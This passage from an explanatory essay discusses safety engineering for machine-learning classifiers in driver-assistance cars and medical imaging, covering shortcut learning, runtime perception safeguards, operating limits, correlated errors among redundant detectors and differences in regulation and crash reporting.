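EASA goes furthest on explanation, since it expects developers to be able to explain a system's behaviour and investigators to be able to analyse it afterwards. But heatmaps have the same weaknesses for aircraft as for X-rays. A heatmap that highlights the runway does not establish that a landing system relies on the runway's edges rather than, for example, the lights that usually surround it.

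### Safeguards while the machine is running

Other parts of the machine can prevent a classifier's error from causing harm. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested one such safeguard on simulated cars that used cameras to follow their lane and keep their distance. They collected examples of how the perception software's estimates differed from the truth in various conditions, then used them to train a second network to predict which true situations could have produced each estimate. For example, if the software estimates that the next car is 40 metres away, the true distance might be anywhere from 25 to 45 metres. The safeguard then makes the car act as if the most dangerous of these possibilities were true.

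The safeguard kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original software had led to unsafe driving. The corrected cars took only 2.8% longer on average, so they had not become safe simply by stopping. Miao and colleagues suggest that the safeguard failed in the other 12 because the learned range did not always include the true situation. A shortcut could cause the same problem, because the method relies on experts to list the conditions that affect perception. If none of them thinks of missing stripes, the range may not include a pedestrian whom the detector has missed.

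A simpler safeguard is to set operating limits, so that the car drives itself only on certain roads, at certain speeds or in good weather. But a car often uses another classifier to decide whether it is within its limits, as in the hands-off example. If that classifier has learned to recognise suitable motorways by their crash barriers, it could approve an unsuitable road that also has them. Checking the car's position against a map would provide evidence that does not depend on the image.

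When a car goes beyond its operating limits, it needs a fallback, such as slowing down, handing over to the driver or stopping. Each has risks. Drivers may not be paying attention, and a car that stops in a fast lane becomes an obstacle like those the two Fords hit.

Redundant sensors are a common safeguard in engineering, but their benefit depends on the sensors making independent errors. Suppose two detectors each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians. If their errors are independent, they will both miss only about one of the 10,000. Now suppose both detectors rely on crossing stripes, and their errors are independent only within each row of the table.

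| | Pedestrians | Missed by each detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes visible | 9,900 | 40 | 0.2 |
| No stripes | 100 | 60 | 36 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | about 36 |

Each detector still misses only 1%, but together they miss 36 times as many people as the simple calculation predicts. A third detector with the same shortcut would reduce the figure only to about 22, whereas three fully independent detectors would almost never all miss the same person. If the detectors gave identical outputs, a second one would not help.

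Using different kinds of sensor can break this link, but only if at least one of them cannot detect the cue. Radar hardly registers paint, so a radar detector is unlikely to rely on stripes. But cameras, lidar and radar can all register how far someone is from the kerb. If developers train all the detectors on the same recorded drives, each could learn that objects in the middle of the road are rarely people. Developers should therefore test the complete system on cases without the suspected cue and count the pedestrians that every detector misses, since this number cannot be worked out from separate results for each detector.

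### Engineering and medicine compared

Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, compare medical AI with AI in other industries and recommend that hospitals adopt explicit operating boundaries, with mandatory review by a doctor for risky or uncertain cases. A medical device's intended use is often only a statement in the instructions, and nothing stops a hospital from moving a classifier to another ward. In other industries, engineers are more likely to build the limit into the machine. A chest X-ray classifier could similarly refuse images from a department where nobody has tested it. Having doctors review low-confidence cases would help less, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut can be confident when it is wrong.

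Engineers are also more explicit about how a technical weakness leads to harm. Under ISO 21448, they should connect an insufficiency to a triggering condition and then to a dangerous event, while medical submissions often focus on overall accuracy. A safety case makes missing steps in this chain easier to spot.

Another advantage of crash reporting is that it does not depend on someone first suspecting a shortcut, as reports of faulty medical software often do. Since 2021, US manufacturers have had to tell NHTSA about certain serious crashes they learn of if driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the event, whether or not anyone blames the software. Under a similar rule, a hospital would report every seriously delayed diagnosis in which a classifier had read the scan. Crash reporting is still far from complete. According to the NTSB, of the 35 reports that Ford filed up to December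 2025, at least 16 began with information from the driver or a representative, and only two listed the car's own data link as the source.

Medicine has much better public evidence about what particular classifiers rely on. Researchers outside the manufacturers have split test sets by whether patients had chest drains, edited markers out of X-rays and tested products at new hospitals, partly because they have large collections of images with diagnoses. Comparable tests are hard to run on the software in cars on sale when companies keep that software and much of the crash data secret. Medicine also has a stronger tradition of randomised trials, which can measure how a classifier changes people's decisions as well as how often it is right.

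Regulators also check most medical classifiers before sale, though imperfectly. But when Ford built the cars in the two crashes, the United States had no minimum safety standards for their driver assistance features, and the NTSB is still calling for such standards for partial automation. If regulators write these standards, they could include the rule on named cues proposed for medical devices and list crossing stripes as one of the cues.
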